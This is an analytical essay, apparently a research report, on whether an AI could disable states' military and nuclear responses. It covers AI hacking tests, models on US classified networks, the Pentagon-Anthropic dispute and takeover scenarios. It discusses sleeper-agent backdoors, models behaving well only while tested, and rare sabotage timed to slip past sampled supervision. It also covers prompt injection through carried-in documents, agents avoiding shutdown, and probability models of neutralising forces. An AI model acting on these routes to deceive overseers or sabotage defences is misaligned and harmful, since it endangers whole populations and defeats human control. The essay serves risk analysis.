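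Balassone and colleagues call the second network "military", but it represents a health provider and a government agency. Most of them work for a company that develops such agents. Opus 4.6 is much weaker than the models that completed Zero Energy. The researchers credit the network's layout because the outcome did not depend on which model defended it. However, in earlier work an AI facing no defender broke through the same layout after about 48 hours in total, while attackers in the defended runs had about five and a half hours. The researchers think more time would not have helped because the attackers had started repeating themselves, but a stronger model might not get stuck.

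The defenders also did some of the damage. One caused five incidents by tightening security too aggressively, and others locked themselves out of their own systems. A military that hands its network defence to AI might have the same trouble during a real attack.

**Custom or analog hardware.** Cooling Tower comes closest to testing this, but it is a simulation. Irregular's test includes real hardware, all of it off the shelf. Nobody has published a test of an AI against encryption equipment, a very-low-frequency receiver or a 1970s command computer. An AI could presumably learn a lot from manuals, if it had them. The designers of Stuxnet reportedly also needed the actual machines to practise on, and an AI would have to get hold of the equipment it was targeting, or reach someone who had it.

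A model in a cyber range sees the result of every command immediately and can then try something else. The Astra models' experiments depended on this. An attack that takes hours in a range would take more than 16 months on an isolated network if it needed 500 exchanges with the network and a person carried one drive in and out each day. An AI might avoid the wait by getting a copy of itself, or a smaller model, onto the network. Just Security describes small models that make decisions on a compromised computer without outside guidance, and says Google has found early versions in real attacks. No public test has measured how well such a model works when it is cut off.

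An attacker that wanted a command system to fail at a chosen hour could not rehearse on the real one. Cyber ranges, the simulated networks used to test AI hacking, don't measure whether an AI could time a failure without rehearsal, because the test ends once the AI reaches its goal.

None of these tests covers physical access, such as getting past a guard, entering a locked room or having an employee carry something inside. A test could measure whether an AI can trick or bribe someone into carrying something inside, but it would test persuasion as much as hacking and would be hard to run ethically.

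The longest public test runs last a few days, while Chinese hackers kept access to some American utilities for at least five years. The tests probably understate what an AI could achieve with months to work, and they don't show whether it could stay hidden that long. In tests by Balassone and colleagues, defenders usually detected the attacker within eight minutes to a little over two hours, though they missed it entirely in three runs.

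All of these tests also use one target at a time, whereas neutralising a state means disabling many together.

### Agents that could run whole campaigns

In March 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, proposed a category for the AI systems that would worry it most. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues) defines these as systems that can run a multi-stage hacking campaign on their own, at the level of state-linked hackers or the best criminal groups. They would also have to keep themselves running by finding computing power and money, coordinating their copies and avoiding shutdown. None of the tests above measures all of these abilities.

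The Just Security version sets the minimum for the category at an operation that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. The full report sets it at the third of five levels on a RAND scale, that of organised cybercriminals. At the fifth level, a leading state can commit up to 1,000 people and $1 billion to one operation. Disabling another major power's nuclear command would presumably take an operation near the top of that scale, so an AI could qualify for the category and still be far from able to do it.

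The report predicts that these agents will attack "well-defended networks" for weeks or months, but it is much vaguer about isolated ones. In one of its fictional scenarios, an agent escapes from an American intelligence agency's test environment into a classified network and later turns up on the internet. The investigators in the story do not know how it crossed the air gap, and the report doesn't suggest a way.

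Their main worry about nuclear systems is accidents. An agent might spread into a military network that also supports nuclear command, or a government might mistake an ordinary intrusion for an attack on its nuclear forces. They want states to promise not to use such agents against nuclear command, control and communications systems. They consider loss of control unlikely with the earliest agents, because an agent would have to sustain itself and resist shutdown.

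By extending past trends, the report gives a rough estimate that these systems could be feasible between 2028 and 2030. It used AISI's older doubling time of eight months, so the same method would now give an earlier date. The method assumes that performance on short tasks predicts performance in long campaigns, which nobody has shown.

### Whether the gap will last

The remaining gap is arguably different in kind from the ones AI has already closed, because much of what the tests leave out, such as getting software carried across an air gap, has little to do with hacking skill. A model that completes every cyber range might still wait weeks for an employee to plug in a drive. These tests are even less relevant to a submarine crew that already has its orders.

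But people have repeatedly been too confident about what AI could not do in cyber tests. In April 2026 AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, partly because its test ranges had no defensive software. The Zero Energy range, which took five months to build, did have such software. AISI expected no public model to complete it in 2026, according to Diario TI, but the Astra models did so the first time AISI tried them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, had come out only in July. Haigh expects freely downloadable models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027. If they do, a hostile AI would not have to come from one of the leading companies.

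This record is a good reason to expect fast progress wherever testers can build a missing condition into a range, such as live defenders, unfamiliar software or longer campaigns. A model that beat Zero Energy in every run might well beat a competent security team within a year or two. The record is much weaker evidence about locked rooms and air gaps. An AI would get past those by deceiving people or tampering with suppliers, and hacking scores measure neither directly, although models are already good at the sort of hacking needed to break into a supplier's connected computers.

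AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to start some runs outside the network and others inside. Comparing the two would show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in. The outside runs will presumably still begin with some connection that the AI can attack, which a truly air-gapped network would not have.

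## AI systems already inside military networks

An air gap keeps out unapproved software, but staff can bring in whatever they choose, and since 2024 the US military has brought some of the most capable AI models available onto classified networks. These models don't have to get past the guards and locked doors that the cyber ranges leave out. Nearly all the evidence is American because other governments have published much less about their military use of AI.

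### Which models run where

The Pentagon rates cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Impact Levels 4 and 5 cover unclassified information that still needs protection. Level 6 covers information up to Secret, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

The largest deployment is unclassified. GenAI.mil, a secure portal for the military's staff and contractors, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says that more than 1.3 million people used the portal in its first five months and that they deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. But in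 September 2026 an official with access, quoted in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, could not build agents, connect the service to other software or use it in an email inbox. The department may be counting simple customised assistants as agents, or some units may have more access than others.

Claude, Anthropic's model, was on classified networks well before the portal opened. American intelligence and defence agencies have used it since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms, including Palantir's Maven, which gathers intelligence from many sources and helps staff find targets.

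In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes agreements to build prototypes for fighting, intelligence, logistics and automated decision-making. One contract covers OpenAI's deployment on a classified network. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

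On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of them mainly supply computing rather than models. Breaking Defense reported that some were still settling contract details and that the Pentagon had not said when the models would be available, so the announcement is weak evidence that all eight companies' systems are running. The evidence is better for two of them, because in September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, compared how Maven's users liked the newer OpenAI models and Grok.

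The official tasks for the classified models are vague: combining data, improving situational awareness and supporting decisions in "lawful operational use". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai points to a more specific plan, the "Agent Network" in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which is meant for campaign planning, battle management and decision support.

### The dispute over Claude

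The most detailed public information about how these models run came from a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In autumn 2025 the two were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon insisted on the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Hegseth said no supplier would have a veto over the department.

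On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused a final demand, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two different laws. The California court struck down one in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, ruling that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on 18 November that the government opposes the request.

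Both courts had to consider whether a company can interfere with a model after the military has installed it. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour, in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not, and the government did not rebut that evidence. An installed model is static, and the company can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what staff type into it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving. The two restrictions were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

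The government later dropped the claim about interference after installation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges' reasoning that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Whatever the merits of the case against Anthropic, every supplier shapes its new versions this way. Isolation prevents outsiders from changing an installed model, but the military itself installs a new one whenever it wants better performance.

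The dispute also showed how long it takes to remove a model. In early March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to do so. About six months later, Michael told reporters that roughly 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of press coverage, quotes him saying on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", which leaves room for other uses. Staff who discovered that a model was dangerous could switch off its servers much faster, but they would lose whatever work it was doing. Removing software that contractors had written with the model's help would be harder than removing the model itself, and the California court found that contractors had used Claude to varying degrees in building products for the government.

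### AI in nuclear command

No public document confirms that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models, runs inside the American nuclear command system. The closest example in the court order is the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads but does not transmit launch orders. The agency issued stop-work orders to Anthropic after Trump's announcement, so it had been paying for some work that involved Claude.

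Most proposals for using AI in NC3 concern warning data. Agahi (2026) says in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically and leave the interpretation to people. AI could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than analysts can, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would do this. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify it as a missile or something else. Other proposals would compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or look for readings that suggest a faulty sensor.

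Many of these tools would be narrow pattern recognisers, unlike chatbots. They would have no plans of their own, which makes them poor candidates for a hostile AI, but they could still make mistakes. Officials and analysts have also discussed using AI to draft plans and predict when equipment will need maintenance. Maintenance is the least contentious use, but a program that wrongly declared a relay aircraft fit or unfit to fly would still affect the thin line.

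The main role that governments have ruled out for AI is deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, then the main public statement of US nuclear policy, promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 covered only the decision to use the weapons. A month later, Congress declared in its annual defence act that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on messages from commanders and the need for human action to carry out a President's order. The act states a policy and does not ban any particular system.

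The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) argues that keeping a "human in the loop" is necessary but not sufficient. AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, so it can influence how leaders detect threats and judge an enemy's intentions even if it has no role in launching weapons. The organisation says it is unclear what human control means when leaders depend on AI assessments, or when AI has shortened decision times so much that people need AI to keep up.

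The organisation wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are independent, periodic examinations of whether a country's nuclear systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. The organisation says AI may undermine all three assumptions. AI may also make reviews go out of date faster. The Pentagon might replace a model several times during a single review, so reviewers would probably learn more from examining how the Pentagon tests and approves models than from studying any one of them.

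### Working from the inside

An installed model avoids some of an outside attacker's problems but not others.

| Task | Outside attacker | Installed model |
|---|---|---|
| Getting software onto the network | Needs a person, a drive or a tampered product | Staff have already done it |
| Learning what is on the network | Has to explore without being noticed | Can read whatever staff give it |
| Changing files or running programs | Has to steal or break permissions | Has only the permissions staff grant, unless it also breaks in |
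| Communicating with the outside | Needs someone to carry data in and out | Needs the same |
| Hiding its activity | Any activity is suspicious | Staff expect it to be active |

An AI model's permissions determine what it can do inside a military network. A model that only answers questions about documents can mislead the person asking, but it can't delete a file or send a message. An agent that can run programs and edit files can do much more, and might also find a software flaw that lets it exceed its permissions. The tests of AI hacking ability are more relevant here than to an attacker outside an air gap, because most of them begin with the model already on the network. But a model on a Secret planning system would still have to cross further boundaries to reach the equipment that sends emergency action messages, and it could not reach the sealed authenticators that crews hold.

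Copies of a model on different classified networks also can't communicate freely with each other or with copies outside. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a shared message board, which would not exist between properly separated networks. Identical copies might still act alike without communicating, for instance in response to news of a war, but they could not detect that one of them had failed. Staff routinely bring in documents from outside, and an outside AI could put instructions into text it expected them to carry in, a form of attack called prompt injection. This channel would be slow, one-way and unreliable.

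Supervision is much better at catching frequent sabotage than rare sabotage. Suppose a model gives staff 10,000 answers a day, and they check a random 2 percent and recognise every false answer they check. If the model falsified 100 answers a day, staff would have about an 87 percent chance of catching at least one on the first day. If it falsified only one answer, on the day that mattered most, the chance of catching it would be 2 percent.

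Michael called the Pentagon's past reliance on a single model a mistake, because the supplier might fall behind its competitors. The eight agreements might also reduce the danger of a common-cause failure, since a flaw in one model would not affect every headquarters. But developers train their models on much the same text with similar methods, so the models may share flaws.

### Misaligned models, tampered models and misled officers

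A model might already be misaligned when the military receives it, meaning that training gave it goals its developers did not intend. The California court noted that models can produce responses that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk is greater when they act with little supervision. The Pentagon's tests, which give a model prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people, would catch some of this. But a model could pass if it recognised the test and behaved well until it was over. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, which is reassuring about Anthropic but doesn't show that other suppliers' models are safe.

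The hostile party might instead be outside the model, such as a foreign spy agency, an employee of the developer or another AI that tampers with the model before installation. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A tester who never gave the model the right cue would see nothing wrong. Michael's memo warned about hidden "backdoors" of this general kind, but the California court found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could have used one to reach a deployed model. The better safeguards against tampering, such as restricting who can change the training data, are at the developer, where a military network's air gap offers no protection.

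A model might also mislead officers simply by being wrong, without being misaligned or sabotaged. Agahi compares nuclear warning with conventional targeting in the 2026 war with Iran, when American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly shortened the process. She cites the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on AI assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence. She worries that nuclear warning software may correctly detect a launch without taking into account the political situation that would show whether it was an attack.

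AI could help or hurt in false alarms like those of 1979 and 1980. Software that looked for odd readings might well have flagged the nonsensical numbers of 1980. But officers exposed the false alarms of both years by comparing their displays with the sensors, and they might lose that check if one program combined all the sensor data into a single assessment and they could no longer see the separate data. A program could also mistake a real warning for a sensor fault.

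A misaligned or tampered model could behave normally for a year and then give false answers, or stop working, on the day of an attack. An honest but unreliable model makes mistakes all along, so staff have some chance to learn when to distrust it, and its mistakes are unlikely to affect several headquarters at once. Bad advice is therefore probably the most common of these risks but the least useful to an AI trying to neutralise a state. A model that rarely refuses orders is more useful to a commander, but it would probably also be less likely to refuse harmful instructions from an intruder in the network.

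### Control and influence

Many officials say that leaders will never hand nuclear decisions to AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. Their claim is credible because presidents and general secretaries guard this authority more closely than any other. They would gain little by giving it to a machine, since a state with submarines at sea does not have to fire within minutes. A launch also physically requires people, who hold the codes and turn the keys.

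The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation, although a crew reportedly remained in its bunker. In the war game by Schneider and colleagues, some teams wanted to automate retaliation once they feared for their command system. A government that came to expect an attack on its leaders might find automation more attractive than it does today.

People who worry about influence can accept all of this. They argue, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative does about crises between states, that a leader who relies on an AI's assessment controls the decision but perhaps not its outcome. The disagreement depends largely on whether leaders would have another source of information and enough time to consult it. An officer at NORAD can telephone a radar crew, but an officer looking at a pattern that the software found in thousands of intelligence reports has nobody equivalent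 to call and would need hours or days to read the reports.

The promises of human control are also mainly meant to prevent launches that nobody ordered. An AI that wanted to leave a state unable to respond would instead need to prevent a launch or mobilisation. It could try to do this by persuading staff that failures across several networks were unrelated faults, or that another country was responsible. A human would still make every decision, so the Biden-Xi statement would not apply. The American promise also covers the actions that inform a President's decision, but it does not cover conventional forces. Those forces depend much more on the classified networks where the Pentagon is installing the models.

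## How much capability neutralising a military response would take

An AI model inside some military networks would still need the rest of a state's forces to fail at about the same time and stay out of action until the AI had won. There seems to be no published estimate of how likely an AI of a given ability would be to achieve this. Most published analyses deal with related questions, such as human extinction or war between states. A simple calculation with invented numbers can at least show which unknowns matter most.

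### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that a state has n independent means of response, such as a submarine on patrol, a bomber wing or an army division with its own radios, and that an AI has a probability p of disabling each one. The probability that it disables all of them is pⁿ. If n is 20, this is about 12 percent when p is 0.9 and about 82 percent when p is 0.99. An improvement that would look modest in a test against single targets therefore makes the whole attack nearly seven times as likely to succeed.

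Real forces share software, suppliers and satellites, so a common-cause flaw could disable everything at once. Let c be the probability that the AI has found one. If it hasn't, it must still disable the 20 one by one, so the chance of complete success becomes c + (1 − c)pⁿ. With c at 0.2 and p at 0.9, that is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.12, or about 30 percent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that if essential institutions come to depend on the same AI models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated, which is a reason to expect c to grow.

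A defence planner could reduce the 30 percent to about 21 percent either by doubling the means of response to 40 or by halving c. Going beyond 40 would hardly help, because extra means of response, like extra communication routes, don't protect against a shared flaw.

The same formula gives wildly different answers for all nine nuclear-armed states together.

| Assumptions | Chance of neutralising all nine |
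|---|---|
| 20 independent means in each state, p = 0.9 | About 6 in a billion |
| The same, with a separate 20 percent chance of a common flaw in each state | About 2 in 100,000 |
| The same, with a 20 percent chance of one flaw common to all nine | 20 percent |
| 20 independent means in each state, p = 0.99 | 16 percent |
| 20 means each for the United States and Russia, five each for the other seven, p = 0.99 | 47 percent |

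A flaw common to all nine nuclear-armed states would help the attacker enormously, but such a flaw seems unlikely in their nuclear forces. The United States and Russia developed their command systems separately, and neither system is likely to have much in common with North Korea's. Some nuclear forces are linked. Britain's submarines, for example, carry American-made missiles. Conventional headquarters probably have more in common, because armies around the world buy the same commercial operating systems and network equipment.

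### The assumptions behind the percentages

The formula gives every target the same p, which hides the importance of the hardest one. No matter how the outcomes are correlated, the chance of disabling every target can't exceed the chance of disabling the hardest. If outcomes are independent, an AI with a 99 percent chance against each of 19 targets but only a 10 percent chance against a submarine at sea has about an 8 percent chance against all 20. Getting better at hacking ordinary networks could raise that to at most 10 percent.

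The calculation also assumes that one surviving force is enough to defeat the AI. If the AI could withstand two, its chance of success with n at 20 and p at 0.9 would rise from 12 percent to 68 percent. An AI scattered over thousands of companies' servers could withstand more surviving forces than an AI confined to a few known data centres, so the hacking ability it needs depends a good deal on how well it has hidden.

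Repairs would make it harder for the AI to keep a military response disabled. Suppose the AI disables all 20 means of response, and defenders have a 2 percent chance per day of restoring each one. The chance that all 20 are still disabled a week later is about 6 percent. The AI could attack again, but by then staff would know something was wrong and could disconnect equipment or go back to radios and paper.

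Preparing an attack risks discovery. If each of 20 intrusions has a 1 percent chance of discovery per month, the defenders have about an 18 percent chance of finding at least one within a month and about a 91 percent chance within a year. Finding one wouldn't necessarily expose the others, but it would give the defenders a reason to look for them. An AI that could prepare in weeks would need much less luck to stay hidden than human hackers who take years. But speed may also make an intruder easier to detect. According to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, states that automate their hacking might gain speed but would be more likely to make mistakes or give themselves away.

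The AI would also have to estimate p without a rehearsal. If it believes p is 0.99 and the true figure is 0.95, it expects to succeed 82 percent of the time but actually succeeds 36 percent of the time. An AI that expected people to shut it down after a failed attempt might therefore wait until it was very sure. This caution offers some protection, but only against AIs that judge their own chances well.

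### What has kept cyberattack tactical

Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (RAND, 2026) that people have long described cyber weapons as strategic, but states have almost always used them for tactical purposes. He describes three limits on cyber operations. Attackers couldn't be confident about what their operations would do, they had to work through complex classification structures (presumably the secrecy rules that keep military planners from learning what their own side's hackers can do), and they struggled to find enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

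Sulmeyer thinks AI will affect all three limits but will mainly relieve the shortage of experts, which in his view has done the most to prevent strategic results. CNAS (2025) likewise describes human labour as the bottleneck, since sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work.

If an AI had to attack 20 means of response in each of nine states, and each operation took 5,000 hours of expert work, the total would be 900,000 hours, or about 450 people working for a year. A large intelligence agency might have that many suitable experts, but they could do nothing else that year. A million copies of a capable AI would finish in under an hour if they could divide the work perfectly. They couldn't, because much of the time in such operations is spent waiting, for instance for somebody to carry a drive into a closed building, and adding more copies wouldn't shorten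 those delays.

Sulmeyer is writing about states, and his second limit might matter less to an AI acting on its own, which would have no classification rules to follow. His first limit would remain, because an attacker needs details of a closed system to predict what an attack will do to it, and the system's owner usually keeps those details secret. The wartime operations against Iran reportedly depended on years of intelligence work to gather such details. AI does least to remove this first limit, which may also be the one that most affects p for the hardest targets.

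Maschmeyer (2026), in *Lawfare*, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because it is good at detection and poor at deception. *AI in Cyber Conflict* similarly concludes that automation will probably not make a "cyber Pearl Harbor" more likely, because attackers lose more in effectiveness than they gain in efficiency. The test results from September 2026 partly fit this view. GPT-6 Astra broke into far more commercial products than its predecessor, but was barely better at evading detection.

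However, detection helps only on networks that somebody monitors, and the Pentagon's testers have often found that operators missed even conspicuous intrusions. Deception also matters mainly during preparation, because an attacker no longer needs to hide once it starts shutting systems down. If AI shortens preparation from years to weeks, the attacker may not need to be good at deception. The optimists about defence have a stronger case when an attack requires a long stay in a well-monitored network, as an attack on a nuclear command system probably would.

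### RAND's extinction study

In May 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, summarised it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. Working with an engineer and a mathematician, he tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, and left aside whether it would try.

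They concluded that an AI would need four things, and that its project would fail without any one of them:

- extinction as an objective;
- control over the equipment that does the killing, for example missile launch systems or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people, since it would still have to finish the job after society began to collapse.

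Vermeer thinks that somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

RAND's finding about nuclear weapons is reassuring only about extinction. Its researchers assumed that an AI could somehow launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, and judged that some people would still most likely survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Because this scenario assumes the AI has already defeated the locks, codes and crews that protect the weapons, the finding does not show how hard that would be, or whether an AI could stop states from using their weapons.

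The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that people who seize power rarely do it by killing all their subjects. It pointed to the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the Dutch population. The Netherlands surrendered afterwards. An attacker needs to show enough strength and disable enough of its opponent's ability to resist. Once in control, it can cause extinction by any means and at any pace.

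The organisation is right that taking control usually requires far less killing than extinction would, but Rotterdam doesn't show that it is easy. The Netherlands surrendered after five days of fighting, with German troops in the country and German bombers able to destroy another city. Even then, the Dutch government escaped to London and continued the war from there. An AI that could shut down networks but had no army or bombers would find it much harder to frighten a government into surrendering, especially one with nuclear weapons. The proportion of people killed is a poor measure of the effort required because it leaves out the forces that made the threat believable.

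A reader on LessWrong, where the reply appeared, defended the study by saying that RAND had deliberately limited its scope to extinction. That defence seems fair, but it also means that the study isn't evidence that an AI takeover would be hard. The Observatory adds that the full report treats two nuclear routes as serious risks: deceiving people with authority over the weapons, and gaining unauthorised control of nuclear systems.

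RAND's four requirements for extinction change when the AI's aim is control. The AI would need a different objective, and it would not need the ability to carry on alone, because a conquered population could keep the power stations running. It would still need people's help and enough secrecy. But it would also have to deal with organised armed resistance, much of which would collapse along with society in an extinction scenario. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore separate extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and insist that each needs its own evidence at every step.

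### Second-strike forces and a large lead in AI

An attacker that can't silence a nuclear force might try to find and destroy the weapons before anyone fires them. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a state with a large lead in AI might be able to do this to a rival by the mid-2030s. He lists six requirements for a successful first strike and says that cost has been the main obstacle to meeting them.

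| Requirement | Why it has been hard | What a large AI lead might add |
|---|---|---|
| Beat launch on warning | The victim can fire before the first warhead lands | Ways to confuse or delay warning; submarine-launched missiles on low, fast paths, covering 2,000 km in 10 minutes |
| Find and destroy submarines | They hide at sea, and the attacker must destroy all of them within minutes | Radar and laser satellites to find them, underwater drones to follow them |
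| Find and destroy mobile launchers | China and Russia can disperse them during a crisis | The same radar satellites |
| Destroy silos | Each needs almost a direct hit | Faster and more accurate missiles |
| Stop surviving missiles | Interceptors cost more than missiles | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Fallout would kill tens of millions | Accurate low-yield weapons, with perhaps tens of thousands of deaths |

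Most of this is about building hardware cheaply, and hacking plays a minor role. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military equipment to about a tenth, mainly by doing the work of engineers, lawyers and administrators. He supports this with the accounts of two rocket launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their budgets on research and development and another 21 or 22 percent on administration and sales.

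Those accounts don't quite support his factor of ten. If AI made research and administration free, the companies would still bear their production costs, which are 31 to 51 percent of their spending, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, production costs would have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent as well. Pimpale's partial answer is that parts are expensive because of testing and small production runs. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its own orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. He also expects larger savings on defence products because they involve so much paperwork.

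His example of missile defence has a similar gap. An interceptor that costs $10 million is a bad way to stop a missile that costs $1 million, and he shows the balance reversing when the interceptor's price drops to $100,000, but that is a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only make the two equally expensive, and the side with the missiles could respond by adding decoys or more missiles.

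Submarines are the hardest part of the argument. Satellite radar can detect a moving submarine's wake, but only in certain conditions. Laser instruments can find a stationary submarine within about 200 metres of the surface if the weather is clear. Pimpale accepts that both methods would reveal positions only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to take over the tracking, and they still have trouble operating on their own. A captain who knew about the satellites could go deeper, slow down or choose cloudier waters, although a submarine has to come fairly near the surface to receive radio orders.

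If the attacker could track each of ten submarines 95 percent of the time, and lost track of each independently, it would know where all ten were only about 60 percent of the time. It would also have to strike at one of those times and be sure that it had located them all. One missed submarine could still destroy several cities unless the missile defence worked very well. Pimpale treats missile defence as part of the same problem because, with good interceptors, the attacker could tolerate some surviving submarines.

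Pimpale thinks AI-driven discovery of software flaws could help an attacker confuse or delay launch-on-warning systems, or make their operators less confident, though he doesn't expect anyone to hack the systems outright. The attacker would have very little time to exploit the confusion, because silos react faster than any other launch platform and, he says, their communications are the hardest to disrupt.

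Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that AI could undermine second-strike forces, for example by locating submarines or directing swarms of drones at command posts, but they doubt that anyone would get far enough ahead. They argue that the step from one generation of AI to the next may never be large enough to provide a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the whole world. On a made-up scale, a state with AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but gain little over rivals at level 29. Rivals could also catch up by stealing the leading model, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI companies can't currently prevent, or could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

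Some of these arguments change when the attacker is a rogue AI. A government that caught up by stealing the leading model might also acquire any unintended goals the model had. Bombing data centres works only if the AI is still in them. But an AI only slightly more capable than the AIs defending the state would still not win easily. Much then depends on whether the defenders' AI systems are reliable.

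Pimpale's projects also need factories, launch pads and years of visible construction. A rogue AI couldn't put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit without the support of a state, but it could wait for a state to build them. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028 and is working on interceptors in space under its Golden Dome programme. If AI came to run such systems, it might gain much of a first-strike capability without having to build it.

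Pimpale expects rival states to enlarge their arsenals, shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning, even before anyone completes the new systems. More weapons would make those states harder to neutralise, and shorter decision times would make an accidental war more likely.

### Ways to win without disabling armies

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay lists infiltrating other people's equipment as one option for an AI, alongside building overwhelming amounts of military hardware and developing very powerful weapons, such as biological ones. He does not claim that an AI would have to disable the world's armed forces. His argument rests on the number of AIs. Using a forecast by his then colleague Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is equivalent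 to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and he expects the number of copies to grow.

Critics have asked for more detail. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to turn Karnofsky's argument into a concrete story and tentatively concludes that he omits the likely geopolitical context and the messiness of real events. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that AI safety researchers mostly describe loss of control in vague and a priori terms. Karnofsky acknowledges that his examples are speculative, but his routes make quite different demands on an AI, and those demands are easier to assess than the full scenario.

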